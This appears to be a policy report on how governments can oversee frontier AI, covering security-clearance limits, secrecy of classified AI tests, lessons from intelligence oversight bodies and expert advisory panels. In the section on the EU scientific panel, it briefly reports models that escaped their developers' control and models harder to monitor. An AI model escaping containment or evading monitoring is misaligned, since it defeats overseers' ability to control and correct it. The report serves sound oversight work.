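Each member of the House of Representatives can have at most two cleared personal staff. These aides cannot have access to SCI or get an interim clearance. Aides shared with a committee count as personal staff, so they cannot have access to SCI either. Senators are normally limited to two cleared personal staff as well, though members of some committees can have a third. An AI specialist therefore has to compete for a place with the people who cover defence and foreign policy.

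The rules suit short fellowships especially badly. A fellow on a one-year posting who needs a Top Secret clearance and waits the average 148 days for it will be unable to read anything classified for 40% of the year. The American Governance Institute's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) include allowing each House member one aide with Top Secret clearance and SCI access. This would help offices that have a suitable specialist, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

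Executive agencies, most often the Defense Department, decide which congressional staff get and keep a clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023). The article notes the constitutional tension in letting the executive branch choose who may examine its secrets, but Congress has never changed the arrangement. Whether Congress could legally clear its own staff is an open question.

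When a covert operation is especially sensitive, the president can inform only the "Gang of Eight" in Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the leaders of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this practice to 1980, when Congress accepted it during the Iran hostage crisis for "rare" cases. By custom, the executive can also tell only the four committee leaders about other sensitive intelligence work.

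The Bush administration first disclosed its warrantless surveillance to this smaller group, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* recounts. One of the four, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff. A leader who learned in such a briefing that a model had failed a classified hacking test would be in the same position. They might not think to ask how many tokens the model could use in the test, and they could not consult staff who would know to ask.

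### Foreign specialists and secret tests

AISI could require every employee to hold a high clearance, as Huawei's evaluation centre did, but it would lose many of the researchers it wants. Much of the world's AI talent is foreign to any one country, and people who move to London for the job normally have to wait two years before they can pass even a CTC. If the job required DV, they would usually have to wait ten.

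The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead varies its clearance requirements by post. One of its technical job notices requires the basic check, states a "strong preference" for people eligible for a CTC, and reserves higher levels for exceptional roles. This opens most of AISI's research to foreigners, but it limits what they can do later. Someone who comes for two years will become eligible for an SC at about the time they plan to leave.

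Testers most need clearances when they test for risks from weapons and serious cyber attacks. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester may need to know which steps past weapons programmes failed at, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Testers also need secure computers, because typing a classified question into a model on the developer's ordinary servers would disclose the question to the developer. The government must therefore run the model on its own secure machines or approve the developer's, and those machines need enough computing power for a fair test.

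Some weapons-related work doesn't require a clearance. For example, FedScoop reported that Scale has published DualChem, its test of chemical risks. An overseer can use public tests like this to check whether a model has relevant knowledge, and reserve its cleared staff for questions that would themselves help an attacker.

Clearance also deters qualified candidates. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, though it gives no number. AI specialists may be especially likely to do so, because they can find another job within weeks. AISI's lighter requirements have probably helped it to recruit, though their effect is hard to separate from that of pay and hiring speed.

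### What secrecy does to the evidence

Scientists find each other's mistakes by reading methods and repeating experiments, but few can do this with a classified test. The order that created the US government's classified hacking benchmark in June 2026 also classified the threshold that determines which models it covers. Officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). That same month, the administration reportedly told the US testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026).

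The secrecy extends beyond the tests. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive details of the wider testing framework, leaving outside researchers, policymakers and allied governments without them. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Developers thus know more than independent scientists about how the government will judge their models, even though the policy was meant to reduce dependence on the companies.

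The government has good reason to hide the test tasks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking tests could help attackers evaluate and improve their systems. Secret tasks are also harder for developers to train on, so they give a more accurate score. Neither reason justifies hiding the government's procedures, such as who decides, how many attempts a model gets and how a developer can appeal.

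Secret findings are also hard to act on. Suppose AISI used SECRET tasks to show that a model could help attackers break into power stations. A regulator would need cleared staff to read the evidence, and would still struggle to justify a fine or a recall in public. The developer's engineers would need to know what went wrong before they could fix it. Campus Technology notes that customers won't know which tests the US government ran, what counted as a pass, or how one model compares with another.

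### Remedies and the evidence for them

Interim clearance, which US rules now call temporary eligibility, lets someone see classified material before the full investigation ends. For contractors' staff, according to Jones, it normally lasts no more than a year, non-citizens can't get it, and officials can withdraw it without an appeal. It also doesn't cover Restricted Data, the category that includes nuclear weapons design, unless the holder already has a final Secret clearance. An interim clearance would therefore be of little use to a newcomer testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon.

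The evidence that interim clearances save time is weaker than it looks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work before the final decision. In the spring of 2026, these early decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones. But an early decision lets someone start a job and doesn't by itself let them read secrets, and only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter. Jones found no official figure for how long an interim clearance takes. These averages suggest that a new tester could be doing unclassified work within a month.

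Britain allows limited access to material above a person's clearance. SC holders can occasionally see TOP SECRET material under supervision, and someone with only the basic check can, in exceptional cases, see SECRET material with written permission. An uncleared specialist could therefore advise on one puzzling result, but couldn't use this access for daily work.

In mixed teams, uncleared researchers build the scaffolds, run public tests and study how to measure ability, while cleared colleagues handle the secret tasks. AISI shows that a government can build a large technical staff this way. But Huawei's evaluation centre also did good work with a fully cleared staff, and nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches.

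A team in which only some members hold clearances has the most difficulty when something fails and someone must read the record of the run to find out why. If the run used classified tasks, the engineer who built the scaffold may not have permission to read that record. The team can reduce this problem by writing an unclassified task of similar difficulty and testing the scaffold on it first.

Governments can also clear outside experts before they need them. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. The best evidence on how much time this saves comes from transfers between employers. Within the Department of War (the Defense Department's new secondary name), accepting someone who already has a clearance at the same level or higher takes up to two days, while clearing a new applicant takes months. The council has no reliable figure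 for transfers between other departments.

US rules make it hard for private evaluators to get staff cleared in advance. Contractors must limit clearance requests to the number of people they need, and Jones quotes a ban on building up "a cache of cleared employees". An AI auditor therefore could not clear 20 specialists in case it needed them to evaluate a future model.

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors, which would avoid this problem because the centres already do classified work. It names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres would check the government's AI tests, but cleared agencies would keep the final decision, much as agencies already do when they approve cloud services. Nobody has tried this for frontier models. The centres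 depend on Defense Department contracts and already work with the agencies whose tests they would assess, so they may be slow to criticise those agencies.

Reports that pair a public version with a classified annex have a longer record. For example, the public part of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the total request for the national intelligence programme, $81.9 billion, but leaves nearly all the details to the annex. This format protects secrets, but a reader of the public part cannot tell whether the money is well spent.

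The Huawei board's annual reports were more useful, because they explained the board's doubts to the public without revealing details that would help attackers target British networks. A public report on a classified AI test could similarly give the verdict, the number of attempts, the token limit and the qualifications of the people who checked it. Exam boards already keep their questions secret while publishing studies of whether the exam measures what it should.

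Five Democratic senators asked for something similar in August 2026. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, on how the administration would identify dangerous models and whether independent experts would take part. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government keep the hacking tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls already use public measures such as processor speed. A threshold based on training compute would have the weakness that Caputo described, so officials would have to revise it often.

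## How have intelligence overseers gained technical knowledge?

Courts and committees have overseen secret technical systems for decades, usually with far fewer engineers than the agencies that run them. In 2009, for example, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret, learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been breaking the court's rules on searching phone records for almost three years. Nobody at the agency had fully understood how the system worked.

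### The NSA's alert list

On 24 May 2006 the court let the NSA start collecting call records in bulk from phone companies. The records showed which numbers had called each other, but not what people said. Almost all of them concerned people under no suspicion, so the court let the NSA search them only with a phone number that it had specific reasons to link to a terrorist group. The NSA had to approve each number against this standard before using it.

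The agency also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains how the system used the list:

1. It compared new call records with every number on the list.
2. If it found a match, it notified the analysts.
3. If the matching number had approval, the system could automatically trace that number's contacts through the stored phone records.
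4. If the number had no approval, the system did not trace it through those records, but could still trace it through other NSA databases.

The first step broke the court's rule, because comparing an unapproved number with the records was already a search. On 15 January 2009, the NSA had approved 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%.

NSA staff had read the rule as covering only "archived data", meaning records already in the databases that analysts searched. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote in its *Order* (2009) that this reading "strains credulity". The court could have corrected it in 2006 if the NSA had described the list accurately. But the agency's first report, in August 2006, stated that all 3,980 numbers then on the list had qualified under the rules. The NSA lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was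 "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. The agency repeated the description in every later report through December 2008. In *Understanding Footnote 14*, DeLong and Hennessey (2016), who had both worked at the NSA, call the inaccurate description inadvertent and point out that it hid the misreading of the rule. The court judged the agency more harshly than they did.

The judges heard only from the government and had no engineers of their own. At a hearing in August 2006, one judge asked an NSA witness to affirm that the report was accurate. This was a reasonable precaution against lying, but it wouldn't help if the witness had misunderstood the system. The NSA later admitted that there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of it.

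A fairly simple check would have exposed the error. The NSA kept a separate table of every number it had assessed, and its own review counted about 27,000 approved numbers and 63,000 unapproved ones in that table. Anyone who could open both the table and the alert list could have compared them, but the court had access to neither. With the proportions of January 2009, checking two numbers picked at random from the alert list would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one without approval.

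Justice Department officials found the problem on 9 January 2009, when they discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing. They emailed the agency the same day to check their understanding. The NSA largely confirmed it five days later, and the department told the court the day after that. The officials had reached the second of the four levels of competence described earlier. They knew enough to ask a good question, and they put it to people who knew the system.

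### Why the court didn't trust the repairs

The NSA first tried to repair the list with new software, then loaded the wrong set of numbers and shut the whole process down on 24 January. An earlier repair had also failed. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that the agency had not checked against the court's standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records deliberately. But two analysts then searched with 280 more unchecked numbers. In February 2009 the agency discovered a second automated tool that had been searching with unapproved numbers since 2006.

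The judge, Reggie Walton, wrote in March that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program" and no longer had confidence in the government. He let the NSA continue to collect records, but required it to get the court's permission for each intelligence search unless somebody's life was in immediate danger. He also refused to treat new software as proof that the agency had solved the problem, and demanded a sworn statement that it had successfully tested each repair.

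Engineers, lawyers and intelligence staff then worked together to diagram the entire system and check each component against the court's rules, which the agency should have done in 2006. The NSA's *Business Records FISA Review* (2013), which dates from 2009 but stayed secret for four years, describes this work. The NSA team found no single cause and blamed a lack of shared understanding among the people responsible for different parts of the programme. The NSA's *Business Records FISA* (2009), a presentation prepared for the court, included a demonstration of how analysts logged on and searched the records. By 30 October, Walton was renewing the programme and letting trained NSA staff share search results, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

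### Seven ways to add technical knowledge

Democracies have tried several ways to give intelligence overseers more technical knowledge. Some began before the NSA's error came to light, and others followed the public argument about surveillance after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the agency's documents in 2013.

| Body | Legal basis | Technical people | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Advisory Group, US Senate | Created by the Intelligence Committee in 1997 | 22 outside experts in 1998 | Whatever the committee can obtain |
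| Outside advisers to the US surveillance court | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | Mostly lawyers, with some technologists | Material the court considers relevant |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Act of Congress, 2007 | A computer scientist among its five members until 2025, plus some staff | Right to agencies' records and to interview their staff |
| Technology Advisory Panel, UK | Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Part-time scientists and engineers | Right to demand documents and information |
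| TIB, Netherlands | Intelligence and Security Services Act, 2017 | One of three members | Written requests from the services, with follow-up questions |
| CTIVD, Netherlands | Intelligence and security acts of 2002 and 2017 | Technical staff | Direct access to the services' systems |
| EOS Committee, Norway | Oversight act of 1995 | Technologists on its staff | Its own searches of the services' systems |

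The seven bodies do different jobs, so their results can't be used to rank them. For example, the TIB can stop an operation before it begins, while the Senate's group can only advise senators.

### Experts who advise from outside

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the American intelligence agencies and helps set their budgets. In 1997 it recruited 22 private-sector specialists to volunteer as its Technical Advisory Group. Many had never worked in intelligence, which the committee considered an advantage, according to its report *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1999 for the Intelligence Activities* (1998).

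The group's 1998 study of the NSA found that the agency might be unable to keep up with changes in communications. After a decade of budget cuts, it had put off modernising its equipment so that it could keep up with its daily work. According to a U.S. Congress report on the committee's work in 1999 and 2000, the NSA's director began reforms in November 1999, a failure of the agency's computers two months later made them more urgent, and the committee moved money from other programmes to rebuild the agency. A second study by the group in 2000 was more hopeful.

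The group had influence because the committee it advised could change budgets. But it had studied whether the NSA could do its job, not whether the agency followed the rules. A specialist who reviewed the agency's equipment and research plans would have had little reason to look at the approval status of numbers on an alert list.

Twenty years later the group helped the committee investigate private companies. Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the committee data on Russian propaganda around the 2016 election, and teams from Data for Democracy, Graphika and the Oxford Internet Institute analysed millions of items. The committee said it could not have done this analysis itself (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2019). It later acknowledged that much of its own volume on social media was based on the teams' two public reports, released in December 2018 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence,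 *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2021).

It is unclear how active the group is now. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, describes meetings with AI experts from companies and universities but has no section on the group. The committee created the group without a law, so it could stop using the group without one.

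The surveillance court's outside advisers have a firmer legal basis. Since 2015 the court has had to keep a list of at least five qualified people. It normally appoints one when a case raises a new or important legal question, and it can appoint someone for their technical knowledge. Georgetown Law's *Official Reports and Judicial Correspondence* explains that the court's annual reports must name the advisers appointed and say how many times it found an appointment inappropriate.

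In 2018 the advisers persuaded the court to reject the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages. The FBI logged its searches without marking which ones looked for Americans, so an overseer could not count those searches or pick out a sample to check. The court ruled that the FBI had to record them separately. It also favoured the advisers' proposal that staff write down a reason before opening the messages they found. An appeal court upheld the ruling on records in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

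This result was useful because later overseers need those records. Still, the court decides when to appoint an adviser and what the adviser may see. An adviser in 2006 would probably have read the same false description of the alert list as the judges. A technologist might have asked for a demonstration but could not have logged on to check.

### The Bulk Powers Review

Britain tried a different approach in 2016, when Parliament was debating a bill on surveillance powers. Critics doubted that the intelligence agencies needed to collect data in bulk, and the Labour Party wanted an independent check before it would support the bill. The government asked David Anderson, a barrister who was then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to examine the agencies' case for four powers:

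- intercepting communications in bulk;
- acquiring records of communications in bulk;
- hacking many devices at once;
- holding large sets of personal data, most of which concern people of no interest to the agencies.

Anderson chose a team of three, all with high-level clearance, who had less than three months to do the work. Robert Nowill was a technical specialist who had worked at GCHQ and the telecoms company BT. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister with experience of secret evidence, and Gordon Meldrum had run intelligence at the National Crime Agency.

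The agencies presented about 60 case studies in which they believed bulk data had helped. The team questioned around 85 officials and compared the case studies with intelligence reports and internal documents, including candid assessments of the powers' usefulness that the agencies had written for themselves. The internal documents were especially valuable because an agency has less reason to exaggerate in a paper it doesn't expect outsiders to read.

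The team also had to decide whether the agencies could have got the same result another way. If an agency credited bulk interception with identifying a suspect, for example, the reviewers would want to know whether it could have found the same person in time by monitoring a few known contacts. The technical specialist was important here because a lawyer can check that an operation succeeded but may not know what else was technically possible.

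Anderson concluded in August 2016 that the agencies had proved their case for three of the powers. For bulk hacking, which they had not yet used, he found a distinct but unproven case. The campaign group Liberty objected that former agency staff had been judging their own work. The objection has some force, since Nowill had worked for one of the agencies under review. But people without that experience might have needed much of the three months to learn how the systems worked, and Anderson published enough of the case studies for readers to follow his reasoning.

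The method had other limits. The agencies supplied the case studies, so the team could confirm that the powers had sometimes worked but found it harder to judge how often they failed. Anderson's remit also didn't cover whether the powers were worth the loss of privacy, or whether the agencies obeyed the rules on using them. His team disbanded when its work was done.

### Britain's permanent panel

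Anderson's only recommendation was to create a permanent panel of technical experts, and Parliament added it to the bill. The Technology Advisory Panel advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office approves and inspects the use of surveillance powers. Its advice covers changes in technology and ways to reduce intrusion into privacy. Anyone who uses the powers must give the panel the information it asks for. In November 2018 the panel brought specialists together to discuss how to measure a loss of privacy, and the commissioner's office published the results. This was worthwhile groundwork, though its effect on any particular decision is hard to trace.

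The panel did not prevent a failure very similar to the NSA's. In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had serious problems with how it stored intercepted data. It could not be sure that it was deleting material on time or controlling who copied it. Fulford found that what MI5 had told the judges who approved its warrants was inconsistent with what it had known for some time. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully for several years.

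The judges had again relied on an agency's description of its own system. Fulford's office had inspectors and the panel had a legal right to information, but that right was useful only if someone knew there was something to ask about. After MI5's disclosure, inspectors examined the storage systems themselves.

### Members who vote and staff who search

The Netherlands gave a technical expert a vote on intelligence operations. Before the intelligence services can hack a computer or tap a cable, a minister must approve the operation, and the TIB, a three-member committee, must then agree that the approval was lawful. At least two members must be experienced judges, and the third has a technical background. The first technical member, Ronald Prins, had co-founded a cybersecurity company.

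In its early years the TIB turned down requests to tap internet cables in bulk because the services had not narrowed the requests enough. That judgement depends on technical detail, such as how much traffic a cable carries and how soon the services can filter out what they don't need. But the TIB rules on a written plan and doesn't watch the operation, which may turn out differently, as the NSA's did.

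A second Dutch body, the CTIVD, checks operations while they are under way and after they end. Its staff, who include technical specialists, can search the services' systems directly instead of waiting for the services to select documents. Its decisions on complaints are binding. In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the services to destroy five large datasets that they had kept unlawfully.

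The Dutch have since moved some oversight from the TIB to the CTIVD. The services complained that technical details changed too quickly for them to describe every step in advance. A temporary law, in force since July 2024, relaxed some advance checks for investigations of hostile states' hacking and gave the CTIVD the power to stop an operation under way. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical member, had resigned over the plan in 2022 because he thought it would leave him with too little to check. Both sides had a point, because an advance check can stop harm before it occurs and a later check can catch a system that doesn't work as its owners described it.

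Norway's EOS Committee has seven members, elected by parliament, and most are not technical experts. They depend on a permanent staff that includes lawyers and technologists. The committee can enter the intelligence services' premises and search their files and computer systems itself. In December 2019 it reported to parliament that the domestic security service, PST, had unlawfully collected information about airline passengers, including many Norwegians.

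Norway and the Netherlands come closest to allowing the check that would have exposed the problem with the NSA's alert list. An inspector with access to both the list and the table of approvals could have compared them without relying on an NSA lawyer's summary. Direct access gives an overseer a way to find errors that the agency doesn't know about, but it doesn't guarantee success. Inspectors have to know a database exists before they can search it, and the NSA itself didn't discover what its second tool was doing until February 2009.

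### The US board and its lost quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counterterrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties. It can read classified records and interview officials. Congress gave it five members, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

In January 2014 the board reported on the same phone-records programme that Walton had restricted. Like Anderson's team two years later, it checked claims of success against secret files, but it reached the opposite result. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme had no adequate legal basis. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Snowden's leak and a court defeat contributed to that decision,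 as did the board, which had removed one of the strongest arguments for keeping the programme.

The board later gained more technical knowledge of its own from two computer scientists. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University became its first technology scholar in 2016, and Edward Felten of Princeton joined as a member in 2018. In 2020 the board reported that the smaller phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection had cost $100 million over about four years and produced only 15 intelligence reports.

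The board can lose its authority simply because its seats are empty. Travis LeBlanc, a former member, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it needs three members to conduct business. The board had already lost its quorum once, as The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) recounts, but its members had first finished several classified reports, including a detailed study of the CIA.

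In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats: Felten, LeBlanc and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. Only the Republican Beth Williams remained, so the board had no quorum and no computer scientist. Felten and LeBlanc sued without Franklin, and their case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA in 2009. In May he ruled that their dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

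The ruling didn't restore a working board. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms it still had no quorum in September 2025, and Williams was still the only member in April 2026. That month the board published a report supporting Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that staff could continue to produce reports under rules the full board had adopted in October 2024 (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told people not to "fall for it".

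The staff's knowledge is still useful, and PCLOB's *Events and Press* shows that Williams has continued to represent the board in talks with the European Union about data transfers. But a one-member board's report can't include a dissent. In 2014 two of the five members disagreed with the majority about the phone-records programme and published their reasons, so Congress could weigh both views. The dismissals also give future members good reason to worry about losing their jobs if they criticise a programme the president favours.

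### Applying this to AI companies

In AI, the closest equivalent to the alert list would be a claim about how a company ran its tests. Suppose a developer reports that it gave its model 50 million tokens for every hacking task. An overseer with only the report is in the same position as the court in 2006, but one who can search the test logs can count the tokens in each run. If one run in 20 had used a lower limit, a random sample of 59 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

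The overseer would need staff who can write such a search and who know what a complete log should contain. This takes less skill than building a new test, and a body as small as the EU AI Office's safety unit could probably find people who can do it. The staff should also ask the developer for a diagram of its whole testing system, like the one the NSA drew of its own system in 2009. If nobody at the company can explain how a figure gets from the model to the published report, the overseer has found a problem even before reading the logs.

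Walton's approach to repairs would also work well for AI oversight. When a developer says it has fixed a weak safeguard, the overseer could demand evidence that the fix works and then try to break the safeguard again. In both 2008 and 2009, the NSA sincerely believed that new software would solve its problem.

Unlike AI companies, however, intelligence agencies belong to the state, and the laws that govern them require their staff to answer overseers. Even the NSA's false reports came to light partly because the government had a duty to correct them. AI companies owe AISI no such duty. The EU AI Office has legal powers, but it may still have to fight a company over trade secrets, records kept outside Europe, or whether a request covers internal logs. The company could also delay releasing a model in Europe, whereas an intelligence agency can't move its work abroad to avoid an inspection.

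In its work on Russian propaganda, the Senate committee had excellent analysts, but they worked with the data that the social media companies chose to hand over, and some of the researchers complained that it was incomplete. Analysts can't check records that a company has left out. Staff who can search an AI developer's logs would therefore be of little use to an overseer unless the law required the developer to keep full logs and penalized it for deleting or withholding them.

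## When do expert advisory panels change decisions?

Several intelligence overseers take advice from part-time experts, and so do the regulators of nuclear reactors and medicines. An advisory panel costs much less than a permanent team, and it can attract scientists who wouldn't take a government job. Members can challenge an assumption that the staff no longer notice, or explain a problem so rare that no overseer would employ a specialist in it. Their support can also make a disputed decision easier to defend. But part-time members can't supervise a company day to day, and they seldom run tests themselves.

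Whether an agency listens depends partly on the panel's rules, which vary a good deal.

| Panel | Who appoints members | Who sets the agenda | Is the advice public? | Must the agency respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after an open call | Mostly the AI Office, though members can start their own work | Opinions are, except for trade secrets and other sensitive material | It must decide on an alert within two weeks |
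| US reactor safeguards committee | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The law, for licence applications; otherwise the commission and the committee | Yes, except for classified material | Staff normally reply in writing |
| US medicines committees | Food and Drug Administration or health secretary | Food and Drug Administration | Yes, with rare exceptions | It must record its reasons but can decide either way |
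| JASON | Its own members | The agency that pays for the study, by agreement with JASON | Often, if the study is unclassified | No |

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act gives the EU AI Office a panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for a renewable two-year term (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as its chair.

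The panel gives the Office access to people its citizenship rule would exclude, because up to a fifth of the members can come from outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The European Commission lists 11 such members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

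The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. It can send one if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members prepare the alert, if they wish on their own initiative.
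2. A simple majority of the panel, 31 people if all 60 seats are full, votes to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or order corrective measures. If it asks for more evidence, the two weeks start only when that evidence arrives.
4. If the Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. If it acts, three panel members advise on the measures.

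This procedure gives the panel a fixed place in the decision, but it has weaknesses. The regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for company documents. Each request needs support from a third of the panel, and only the three members assigned to the task can read what the company sends. If an alert depended on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would come from members who hadn't seen them.

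The payment rules don't help either. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they aren't paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative, even though an unrequested warning may be the most useful thing an independent panel can provide.

The panel also started late. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for the year before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

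By late November 2026 the Commission had reported no qualified alert. Its best evidence that the panel has made a difference is the panel's contribution to the questions the Commission sends to companies. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. Panel members then contributed questions to its requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

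The Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel, or whether its own staff would have asked them anyway. The answers also have to be checked. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results. That work would fall mainly to a safety unit with fewer staff than the panel has members. The Commission can add people to this work by appointing individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but they would then be working as testers and would have to give up any panel task that the job might bias.

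### Reviews that the nuclear regulator can't skip

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) got its legal powers after the government ignored one of its warnings. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie south of Detroit. The committee warned the Atomic Energy Commission that there wasn't enough evidence that the reactor could run safely at that site. The commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the warning confidential.

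Congress was angry, and in 1957 it wrote the committee into law. Since then the committee has had to review each application to build or operate a commercial power reactor, and its report has gone into the public record. The regulator can still reject the committee's advice.

In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant at Fermi 1, and some of the fuel melted. The accident didn't harm the public. The committee hadn't predicted that fault, so the accident doesn't fully vindicate its warning, but it suggests the members were right to doubt how well anyone understood the reactor.

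The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor safety in 1975, can appoint up to 15 members to its advisory committee on reactor safety for four-year terms. The full committee meets about ten times a year and has a small staff of its own. The committee questions the commission's engineers and the company whose reactor is under review, then sends the commission a letter with its recommendations.

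The committee's questioning led the American company NuScale to change the design of a small reactor. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which restrains the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In some accidents the water would boil and condense again, leaving the boron behind. In March 2020 the committee warned that this boron-poor water could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. In July, after the design change, the committee still worried that operators might push such water into the core while recovering from an accident, but it supported approval and left that problem for a later stage.

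This kind of review takes time, and some of it repeats what the regulator's staff have already done. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to cut the committee to the legal minimum and to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". That makes sense for the tenth reactor of a familiar type, but somebody has to decide in advance what is novel, and Boeing's engineers didn't think of MCAS as new. The order left the committee in place because a president can't repeal a statute.

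### How often the FDA follows its committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, has around 30 advisory committees. Most members serve for up to four years, and the agency can add temporary members who know the disease under discussion, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The committees often vote on whether the agency should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision.

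Researchers can use these votes to measure how often an overseer follows its advisers. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 where committees voted. Most were about new products, and fewer were about new uses or safety measures, according to RAPS, a professional society for people in medical regulation. The FDA departed from the advice in 22% of cases, or about 83 decisions. In three-quarters of those, it was stricter than the committee.

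The agency was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided or when the question concerned a product's safety. The researchers found no link with media coverage, members' conflicts of interest or statements by members of the public.

A later study seems to contradict the finding that the FDA is usually stricter than its advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes they could compare. But when the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the agency had usually approved it against the committee's advice.

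The difference comes largely from how long the researchers waited before counting:

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 | 5 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 | 20 |
| Share of disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 73% | 20% |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 73% of disagreements, nearly the same as the earlier study's figure. Companies then had time to collect more evidence, and the agency approved more drugs, including both those the committee had voted for and those it had voted against. The median approval came 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. Many of the approvals after negative votes were therefore probably responses to data the committee had never seen.

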